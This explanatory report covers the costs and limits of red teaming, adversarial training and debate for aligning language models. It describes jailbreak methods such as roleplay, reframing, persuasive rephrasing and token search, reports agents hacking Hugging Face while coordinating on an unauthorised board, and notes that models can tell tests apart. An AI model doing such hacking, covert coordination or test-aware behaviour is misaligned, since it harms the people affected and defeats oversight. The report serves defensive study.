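# The costs of adversarial alignment methods and the disagreement over what they should achieve

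## How alignment through attack and defence works

AI alignment has many definitions, some of them incompatible. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that much current research uses a loose one, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Fuller definitions add a system's goals and values. But scientists know little about what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most research focuses on behaviour, which people can observe and test.

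In adversarial alignment methods, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave, a judge decides which attempts worked, and developers train or guard the system so that similar attempts fail. This takes labour and computing, and it can make the system less useful. It also requires some agreement about what counts as misbehaviour.

That agreement is hard to get, because "as intended" can mean several things. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so it is easy to reconstruct one after the fact. An assistant that answers "make this essay shorter" with a single sentence has followed the instruction but missed the goal. Researchers also disagree about the standard itself. In *'AI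 Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that "alignment" can mean performing tasks reliably, avoiding social harm or preventing an AI takeover. Developers usually respond by writing a specification, a statement of how a model should behave, such as a usage policy or a "constitution". Casper and colleagues regard publishing these documents as an emerging best practice, though they call human disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem".

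### Red teaming, adversarial training and debate

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US military was formally using the term by the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. Red teaming a chatbot mostly involves typing prompts to the target model (the model under attack) and looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*,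 automated this work because the expense of human testers limits the number and variety of test cases they write. One language model wrote the questions, the target answered, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picked out the offensive replies.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, is among the works that count fixing weaknesses, as well as finding them, as part of red teaming. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, uses the term more narrowly, for identifying harms that firms must then act on. The narrower sense is more convenient for discussing cost because finding a weakness and fixing it are separate expenses.

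Adversarial training means training a model on attacks designed to defeat it, so that it learns to withstand them. It began with image recognition, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small to see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Training on such pictures was a natural remedy, but each one took a slow search to produce, and the search had to run during training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a quick calculation of which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, then shifted every pixel slightly that way. They gave ordinary and altered pictures equal weight in training and kept producing fresh attacks against the current version of the model. They described the aim as minimising the worst error an adversary can cause, which is known as a min-max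 problem. For a language model, the attack is a choice of words. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied a similar cycle to detectors of offensive language in conversation. People tried to break the detector, their successful attacks became training data, and the cycle began again.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Each system states an answer to a question, then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which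 sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because good debaters pick out the single line of argument that settles the matter. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

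### One example through the loop

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that talks with readers about a new detective novel. The chatbot may discuss anything in the book except the identity of the murderer, who is the butler.

The publisher first writes a specification, which requires the model to discuss the plot, characters and setting without revealing who committed the murder. It then writes a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what harm they seek. Here the attacker is an impatient reader with an ordinary chat window and a free evening, who wants the murderer's name. A rival publisher with a copy of the model's internal files would be a different threat model and require different tests. Real threat models can be nearly this simple. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which describes safety work on a series of small language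 models, used two personas: a "low-skilled adversary" who asks for harmful content directly, and an "intermediate adversary" who also tries publicly known tricks.

Testers then attack the model by asking for the name outright, claiming to have already finished the book, or requesting a bedtime story with a similar plot. A second language model can turn each idea into hundreds of variants.

A judge, which can be a person, classifier, word list or language model, then decides whether each attack succeeded. "It was the butler" is easy to judge. "Keep an eye on the butler" is harder, and so is a confident answer that names the wrong person. The publisher can then compute the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. If 120 of 1,000 attempts get the name out, the rate is 12%. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. If a tester tries ten wordings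 of one request and one works, the rate over attempts is 10%, but a reader who only needed the name once has completely succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rule for adding up attempts as part of what the rate means.

The publisher has two main ways to defend against the attacks that succeeded. It can train the chatbot on them, pairing each with a better answer. Or it can leave the chatbot unchanged and add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Ofcom lists both retraining and filters among the usual responses, and notes that some firms have delayed or restricted a release instead.

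A chatbot that refuses every question about the novel would pass the security test. The publisher therefore has to check that the repaired version still answers ordinary readers, who might ask which town the story is set in or whether the butler appears in chapter one. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Majumdar and colleagues say that proper red teaming should include verifying that fixes do not introduce new problems. Microsoft likewise monitored the quality of its models' ordinary text throughout safety training.

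After that the loop starts again, because the repaired chatbot is a new target with weaknesses of its own. Microsoft calls its version a "break-fix" cycle and repeated it several times. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the process. In each round, the system attacks the current model with several methods and keeps only the exchanges that produced an unsafe answer. It tests combinations of attack data and training method in pilot runs, then uses the promising ones for full-scale training. A candidate model qualifies if it is safer, still follows instructions and keeps over-refusal within limits. The qualifying candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the next target. The loop stops when no candidate qualifies or after a fixed number of rounds. *ReSI* measures the permitted loss of usefulness against the original model, not the previous round's, so small losses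 cannot add up unnoticed.

### What the loop costs

A simple formula collects the expenses:

Total cost = R × [N × (attack cost + judging cost) + training cost + checking cost]

R is the number of rounds and N the number of attacks in each round. Attack cost is the price of one attempt, which covers a tester's pay or the computing for an attacking model, plus the computing for the target's reply. Judging cost is the price of one verdict. Training cost covers the repair, including any trial runs the developer discards. Checking cost is the price of testing the model's ordinary usefulness afterwards. The formula leaves out some expenses that Ofcom counts, such as staff time for planning and outside research into the harm in question, and a firm may pay for these only once. The formula also stops at release, so it omits the expense of running a safeguard classifier and the harm to users whose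 reasonable requests the system refuses.

Some invented figures show how the terms interact. If the publisher runs 3 rounds of 1,000 attacks, at $2 an attack and $1 a verdict, and spends $500 on training and $300 on checking in each round, the total is 3 × [1,000 × $3 + $800], or $11,400. Attacks and verdicts make up $9,000 of that. If a language model writes the attacks for one cent each, the total falls to $5,430, and human judging rises from just over a quarter of the total to more than half. Cheaper attacks therefore create pressure to make judging cheaper too. Irving and colleagues foresaw the same pressure in debate, where the attack cost is the computing for both sides' statements and the judging cost is a person's time. They called that time expensive and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict in most debates.

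Successful attacks also cost more to find as the chatbot improves. If a share p of attacks succeeds, finding one successful attack costs on average (attack cost + judging cost) / p. At the publisher's original prices, that is $25 when 12% of attacks succeed and $300 when the chatbot has improved and only 1% do. A developer who wants as many training examples from the last round as from the first must raise N accordingly.

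Researchers working on image recognition avoided most of the cost of judging. A slightly altered picture of a handwritten 3 is still a picture of a 3, so Goodfellow and colleagues could copy the label from the original instead of paying people to label the altered picture. A chatbot's new answer has no existing label to copy, so it has to be judged.

### Where agreement has to come in

People must agree at two points in the loop, when they write the rules before the attack and when they judge the answer after it. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two formally. Their threat model consists of the criteria for success, the range of harmful requests that attackers might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. In principle, the criteria determine whether any response to a given request is labelled 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed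 one. In practice, a judge estimates that label, often poorly.

Either the rule or the judge can fail while the other works. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would agree on every verdict, but the resulting success rate would not measure safety. A sensible rule can also be paired with a bad judge. If the publisher's judge only searches for the word "butler", it will flag "I can't tell you whether it was the butler" and pass "it was the man who polishes the silver". Perez and colleagues consider missed attacks worse than false alarms. A person can review the flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but will not see the attacks that the judge missed.

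*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that developers state in advance the threat model, the specific vulnerability they are looking for and the criteria for success, but many do not. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Their paid testers chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn of a conversation, then rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end, so each tester decided both what counted as harmful and how well the attack had worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that it is still common to leave the criterion unstated when the judge is a machine.

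The verdicts are used as training data as well as to calculate a percentage. Ganguli and colleagues used their testers' choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used those scores to shape the assistants' behaviour. If the publisher's judge counts "keep an eye on the butler" as a leak, the next version of the chatbot will learn to stop dropping hints, even if readers of detective novels want them.

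## What red teaming costs and how much testing is enough

A developer who wants people to attack a model must recruit and pay them, build an interface for them to use, and find others to review the model's responses. Few developers publish what this costs. Ganguli and colleagues gave an unusually full account in a 2022 study at Anthropic, which listed wages, working conditions and gaps in the results. The models they tested are long obsolete, but anyone who hires a red team today faces much the same expenses.

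### Paying a crowd

The red team had 324 members, all in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. The researchers recruited 307 of them mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. On Mechanical Turk, a task consisted of five conversations and paid between $7.50 and $9.50. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

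Crowd workers were paid at least $60,000, or about $1.54 an attack. They rated about 35% of their own attacks successful, so each reported success cost about $4.40 in wages. Engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to $600,000 or more, or about $15 an attack and $44 a reported success. A developer who replaces the crowd with a language model saves the wages, which were a tenth of the total or less, but still has to pay for engineers and computing.

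Testers saw two replies to each prompt, which gave them two chances to find a bad one without extra typing. But the attacks were less varied than a pool of 324 testers would suggest. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of them, and some testers were much better at the job than others. A few reused a template for requesting insults, changing only the target and the first letter. This was a sensible way to earn money because pay depended on the number of tasks finished, but it revealed very little about the model.

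The crowd may also have lacked specialists. Some workers asked for help with making weapons or drugs, but the researchers were not sure that these workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from confident nonsense. They suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise, and noted that the red team for the image generator DALL·E 2 had consisted of experts chosen by field.

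Red teaming costs more when it requires experts, because they are needed to judge the model's answers as well as to write the attacks. If a chemist charged $100 an hour and took fifteen minutes to check an answer, each check would cost $25, about sixteen times what Anthropic paid a crowdworker for an entire conversation.

### Reading unpleasant material

After the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues had three people review each of 1,000 conversations, rate how well the attack had worked and tag the kind of harm involved. The reviewers often disagreed in their ratings. The researchers considered reviewing potentially riskier than attacking, because attackers can choose their subject and avoid anything too upsetting, while reviewers have to read whatever somebody else wrote.

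They therefore gave the review work only to the Upwork freelancers, whom they knew better, and set up a chat channel where reviewers could talk to each other and the research staff. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, because specialists in online safety had advised that quotas add to the stress of disturbing content. Most of the attackers were still paid by the task. They got clear warnings, permission to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and advice to take breaks, go for a walk or have a cup of tea with a friend.

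The reviewers seem to have been fine. On a scale from 0 to 4, their ratings averaged 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive. One wrote, "These tasks are so fun, thank you". But the survey was optional and drew only 49 responses from 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could skip conversations or leave. The results are reasonable evidence that this job, with these precautions, did not upset most of the people who stayed, but weak evidence about someone who reads the worst material full time.

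In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues warn that members of Microsoft's red team may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content. They recommend mental health support and procedures that let people step away when they need to. These precautions also cost money, which goes toward the breaks, the conversations that testers skip, and the staff who look after the team.

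### Competitions and bounties

Public competitions now collect far more attacks. The security company Gray Swan invites anyone to attack anonymised models for prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes. That is more than 200 times as many conversations as Anthropic's crowd held in 2022. The prize money for Gray Swan's competitions works out to about 12 cents per conversation.

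The price is low partly because people in a competition generally work for the chance of a prize, whereas Anthropic paid its crowdworkers even for attacks that failed. For the round that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, Gray Swan lists 4,508 red teamers and 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. Only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, broke a model. The 12 cents also excludes the cost of Gray Swan's own staff and the computing for the models' replies.

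Bug bounties pay outsiders for each finding that meets a set standard. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of dangerous requests. If nobody claims the bounty, the company pays no reward, but it can't be sure its safeguards are strong, because the people capable of breaking them may have chosen better-paid work.

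### People and automated attackers

Automated red teaming is meant to be the cheap alternative, and it often is for chatbots. It costs more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often using other software, because a single test can require a lot of computing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reports that 21,730 automated test runs cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each. Those runs tested ordinary abilities and did not involve attacks, but an attack on an agent also requires the agent to work through a task.

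| Effort | Attempts | Spending | Cost per attempt | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd (Ganguli and colleagues) | 38,961 conversations | at least $60,000 | $1.54 | Engineering and computing raise it at least tenfold |
| Public competitions (Gray Swan) | 8.5 million conversations | over $1 million | $0.12 | Prize money only |
| Automated agent tests (Hugging Face) | 21,730 runs | $40,000 | $1.84 | Ordinary tests, not attacks |

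The human attempts in these examples cost less than the automated ones, which mostly shows that "an attempt" can be anything from a few lines of chat to a long piece of work. Costs also vary among automated tests. Hugging Face found that the cost of running one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, varied about ten thousandfold.

Automation is better at coverage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that automatically recombines parts of known jailbreaks into new attacks. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They could test several kinds of danger under identical conditions, which people would find tedious and hard to do consistently. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models.

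A crowd that chooses its own attacks can miss whole types of attack. Ganguli and colleagues trained their models partly on computer code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff also succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowd's work.

That last example suggests that people still have an advantage in finding new kinds of attack. A person can notice something odd in a reply and follow it up, while a program that recombines known tricks will have trouble finding an attack that uses none of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, human expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

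Small expert teams can also find new weaknesses quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reports in its *Updates* that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent and also found new ones. The first exercise took three person-weeks of labour and the second took six. The testers attacked monitoring systems instead of chatbots and had access that the public would not get, so the results can't show which approach finds more per dollar. But they show that the number of attempts is a poor guide to what a red team will discover.

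Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly use automation to cover more risks, and rely on people for specialist subjects, knowledge of other languages and cultures, and judgements about how a reply would affect someone in distress. A developer who follows their advice will have to pay for both the automation and the people.

### What an investigation costs

Even a small team can run up a large bill. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the team used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators had to rely on AI to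 investigate AI, and they warned that this could weaken the investigation.

The work took about six days, so the credits alone cost around $67,000 a day. In October 2026, METR estimated that two months of such work would cost over $10 million. At the six-day rate, two months would cost about $4 million, so the estimate must cover more than a longer run of the same work. METR is a well-funded nonprofit, but seven projects at $10 million each would use nearly all of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026.

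These figures are for investigating an incident, not red teaming, where the team has to provoke the failure itself. They are still useful for anyone budgeting to test agents. Three people's pay for six days is small beside $400,000, so most of the expense was computing. Red teams that use AI to review what agents did will have some of the same computing expense.

### Why testing has no natural end

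A developer with a fixed budget still has to decide when to stop testing. Testers can never try every possible prompt, and Ganguli and colleagues describe the range of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded". A simple probability calculation shows how misleading a good test result can be.

Suppose each attempt to get the murderer's name out of the publisher's chatbot has a 0.1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

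1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a chatbot resists 999 attacks in 1,000, and a thousand readers each try once to get the name out of it, the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. After 3,000 attempts, it is 95%.

In the November 2026 competition, Gray Swan found that attempts on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. By the same formula, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 231 attempts, and the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages.

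Now suppose the publisher runs n tests and the chatbot passes all of them. The true failure rate might be zero, or the publisher might have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the publisher can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If 10,000 readers each ask once, that still allows for up to 30 leaks on average.

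To show that the rate is below one in a million, the publisher needs about 3 million tests without a failure. These would cost $3 million at $1 a test, about $5.5 million at the $1.84 that Hugging Face reports for an agent's test run, and $9 million at the $3 that the publisher originally paid for a human attack and verdict.

If one of n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the publisher needs 4.7 million tests to make the same claim. If it repairs the chatbot instead, the old results don't cover the repaired model and, strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero. These figures also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would leave somebody with 3,000 false alarms to read after 3 million tests.

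Establishing a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone is very expensive, even for a wealthy company. A thousand tests may be enough for a chatbot that might give away a novel's ending, but the developer of a system that could help someone make a weapon would want a far lower failure rate than it can afford to demonstrate.

### Why attackers don't behave like dice

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. Real attackers break these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the defender.

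The 0.1% success rate could be an average in which one person in 1,000 knows a trick that always works and the others know nothing useful. The 63% figure would then be badly wrong for everyone, because an ordinary person could try 1,000 times and get nowhere, while the one who knows the trick would need a single message.

The November competition looks a little like this. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of breaking a model, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet about three quarters of the participants never broke a model. Many of them may have sent only a few messages, as in 2022, when a small share of Anthropic's crowdworkers made most of the attacks. Differences in skill probably explain much of the rest.

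Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from refusals, so the five hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. They also share what works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of its successful jailbreaks used parts from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Once someone posts a working trick, a success rate testers measured the week before is out of date.

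The rule of three has a more serious weakness, because its limit applies only to future requests that resemble the tests. If a red team spends $3 million on variations of the bedtime-story request, it has shown only that the chatbot handles that kind of request. An attacker has every reason to look for whatever the testers missed. Testing a new kind of attack might help with this, but doubling the number of variations does little.

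The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and reported in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart. The models often noticed that their surroundings looked fake or that a task was bait. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but if it does, even a million good results describe only its behaviour in tests, and 3/n is too optimistic a limit for its behaviour elsewhere.

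### Measuring the effort it takes to break a system

When failures are too rare to count, a developer can measure how hard people have to work to find one. Redwood Research tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which studied situations where a single failure could be catastrophic. The researchers used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors then tried to write injury examples that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained the classifier on those it missed.

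Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure before this training and 44 minutes after it. With a software tool that helped them alter the text, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, which is a real improvement, but a contractor could still beat a system meant for high-stakes use in less than an hour.

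The time needed to find a failure depends on the attackers' tools as well as on the classifier. The tool cut that time by about a third before the training and by about 40% after it, although attackers with and without the tool faced the same classifier at each stage. The 44-minute figure therefore applies to a particular group of attackers with particular tools, and a better tool could undo much of the gain from the training. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also measures a model's defences by the time needed to attack it, and calls this "a pretty rough metric". The speaker concludes that some safeguards have improved considerably but all remain vulnerable.

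The measure is rough, but it suggests a practical point at which to stop testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. They borrow a principle from computer security that the defender should aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and they recommend repeated rounds of breaking and fixing to raise that cost. A reader who needs a whole evening to extract the murderer's name could find it faster in the last chapter, so the publisher can stop there, long before it has run 3 million tests.

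The principle is less reassuring when the attacker wants something very valuable or wants to do harm for its own sake. It is also weaker when people can share an attack. A jailbreak that takes $10,000 of effort to find is too expensive for most individuals, but if 10,000 people use it, the cost is a dollar each. A developer therefore has to consider what an attack is worth to everyone who might obtain it.

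Attackers can also choose which model to target. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost someone using its toolkit to find a universal jailbreak in each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. If the model that is cheapest to jailbreak can give an attacker the help they want, the money other developers spent on making their models harder to break may only determine which model the attacker uses.

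## The computing cost of adversarial training

Training a model on a fixed list of attacks from a red team takes fairly little compute. Adversarial training takes more because it keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes, and this search uses most of the compute.

### An attack inside every update

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the min-max problem that Goodfellow and colleagues described as

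min over θ of Σ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the right answer for it. The model f has weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker adds to x whichever change δ, from the set Δ of permitted changes, makes the loss as large as possible. The developer then picks the weights that minimize the sum of these worst losses over the training examples.

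The set Δ expresses the threat model mathematically. For a picture, it might contain every change that shifts each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. For the publisher's chatbot, it would contain every way a reader might ask for the murderer's name.

Adversarial training alternates between an inner search, which looks for a damaging change to each example, and an outer update, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed example. The search rarely finds the most damaging change, so training hardens the model only against the worst one it can find in the time allowed.

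For pictures, the standard search takes k small steps. Each step runs the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to find which change to each pixel would raise it. An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass. With the attack included, it needs k of each to find the change and one more of each to adjust the weights:

Cost of an update ≈ (k + 1) × cost of an ordinary update

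Adversarial training with a K-step attack takes about K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so a 10-step attack takes about 11 times as much. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule and timings that roughly support it. Training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, took 780 minutes without attacks and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, which is about 7 times as long rather than the 8 times expected from the rule.

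The "free" method removes nearly all the extra time by using a single backward pass both to adjust the weights and to change the picture. It trains on the same batch of pictures several times in a row so that the attack can build up, and goes through the whole collection fewer times to compensate. Training took 785 minutes and produced a network that classified about 46% of attacked pictures correctly, slightly more than the seven-step version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures still fell from 95% to 86%.

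Wong and colleagues returned to Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, which other researchers had dismissed as too weak, and started it from a random point. Their "fast" method took 6 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack, compared with 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for multi-step training.

Most of that time saving came from techniques Wong and colleagues borrowed for speeding up ordinary training. When they applied the same techniques to seven-step training, it took 69 minutes. A comparable single-step run took 12 minutes, so the single-step attack itself made training about six times faster. The seven-step network was somewhat more robust, with 51% accuracy under attack compared with 46% for the single-step network.

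Training with a single-step attack could also fail badly. When Wong and colleagues made the step too large, the network still classified 86% of ordinary pictures correctly but got none right under a multi-step attack. It had adapted to the narrow range of attacks used in training. They call this "catastrophic overfitting", and a developer who tested only with the training attack could easily miss it. Adversarial training methods that use less computation carry a similar risk for language models.

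### Why text costs more

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly more like another word. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A backward pass can suggest promising replacements, but the search still has to run the model on many candidates to see which one works. With typical settings, it takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each:

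500 × 512 = 256,000 model evaluations for one attack

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, reports that one such attack on a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) takes 20 minutes on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres. A thousand attacks would keep one A100 busy for two weeks, which is practical for a developer to do once but not after every update.

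### Reusing old attacks

*HarmBench* also proposed R2D2, a method that uses less compute and keeps a pool of 180 attacks. Each update takes eight attacks from the pool, improves them with five more search steps against the current model, and trains the model on the results. The training makes the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and it includes ordinary conversations so that the model remains useful. Every 50 updates, the method replaces a fifth of the pool to maintain some variety.

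The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight attacks from scratch for each update, 4,000 in total, would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours before any training.

R2D2 worked well against token search, the attack it trained on. Token search succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with about 30% against the next most robust model, a version of Meta's Llama 2. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5. *HarmBench* also found smaller gains against attacks that did not resemble token search, and suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

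*MixAT* (2025) later tried several attacks on R2D2 with 40 harmful requests. Token search never succeeded, but persuasive rephrasing, which puts the request in ordinary sentences, worked 65% of the time. R2D2's training had used a lot of computing on token-search attacks and protected the model well against them, but left it vulnerable to rephrasing, which takes much less computing.

### Attacking numbers instead of words

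A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Unlike words, these numbers can change slightly, so a developer can attack the embeddings with the same step-by-step method that works on pictures. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues used ten steps in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), which need ten forward and ten backward passes instead of 256,000 evaluations.

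The altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real token, so nobody could type the attack into a chatbot. The method relies on the hope that a model that resists these attacks will also resist attacks that people can type.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, with mixed results. One version of the method, CAT, adds ordinary conversations to the training. On Google's Gemma and Mistral 7B, robustness carried over much better to token search than to an automated rephrasing attack. On Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters, the success rate of token search fell from 70% to 5%, and that of rephrasing from 27.5% to 15%. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of token search fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but that of rephrasing only from 90% to 77.5%.

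A second version, CAPO, leaves out the ordinary conversations and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. On Microsoft's Phi-3, CAPO reduced the success rates of token search and two other attacks to zero. However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and by the rule of three, no successes on 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7%.

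The measured loss of usefulness depended on the test. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than four percentage points for every model, but Gemma's MT-Bench score fell from 5.8 to 4.6 after CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues say their methods need at least 299 times less computing than R2D2. That figure counts passes through the model and assumes that R2D2 ran 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each. *HarmBench* describes a run one sixteenth that size, which would reduce the ratio to about 19. *MixAT* estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT, a ratio of about 10. Continuous attacks are clearly cheaper, but probably not by a factor of 299.

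Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with one attack step per update instead of ten. By the k + 1 rule, each update should then take about twice as much computation as a normal one, rather than 11 times as much. The single step reduced the success rate of token search by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than ten steps did, but scores on the knowledge tests fell somewhat more. However, they tested this version only against token search, and continuous training tends to be weakest against rephrasing.

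### Mixing the two kinds

*MixAT* is designed to fix that weakness by rewording some harmful requests before attacking their embeddings. About half of its training batches use requests that a language model has reworded with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the rest use the plain requests. The training applies a continuous attack to both. The rewording costs less than $1 a run.

*MixAT* also uses a stricter measure, which counts a model as failing on a request if any of several attacks gets a harmful answer. The table gives the paper's results for Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, and for the released R2D2 model of the same size.

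| Training | Estimated cost | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | Knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 100) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 56.2% | 61.4 | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 77.5% | 56.1% | 50.2 | 33.6% |
| CAT | $20 | 67.5% | 54.5% | 53.7 | 50.0% |
| MixAT | $11 | 15.0% | 55.8% | 54.3 | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some token search | $80 | 7.5% | 55.9% | 54.6 | 56.4% |

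R2D2 and CAT look much weaker on this measure than they do against token search alone. *MixAT* takes less computing than either and resists far more requests. Using more computing therefore doesn't guarantee better protection, and the choice of attacks to train on seems to matter more.

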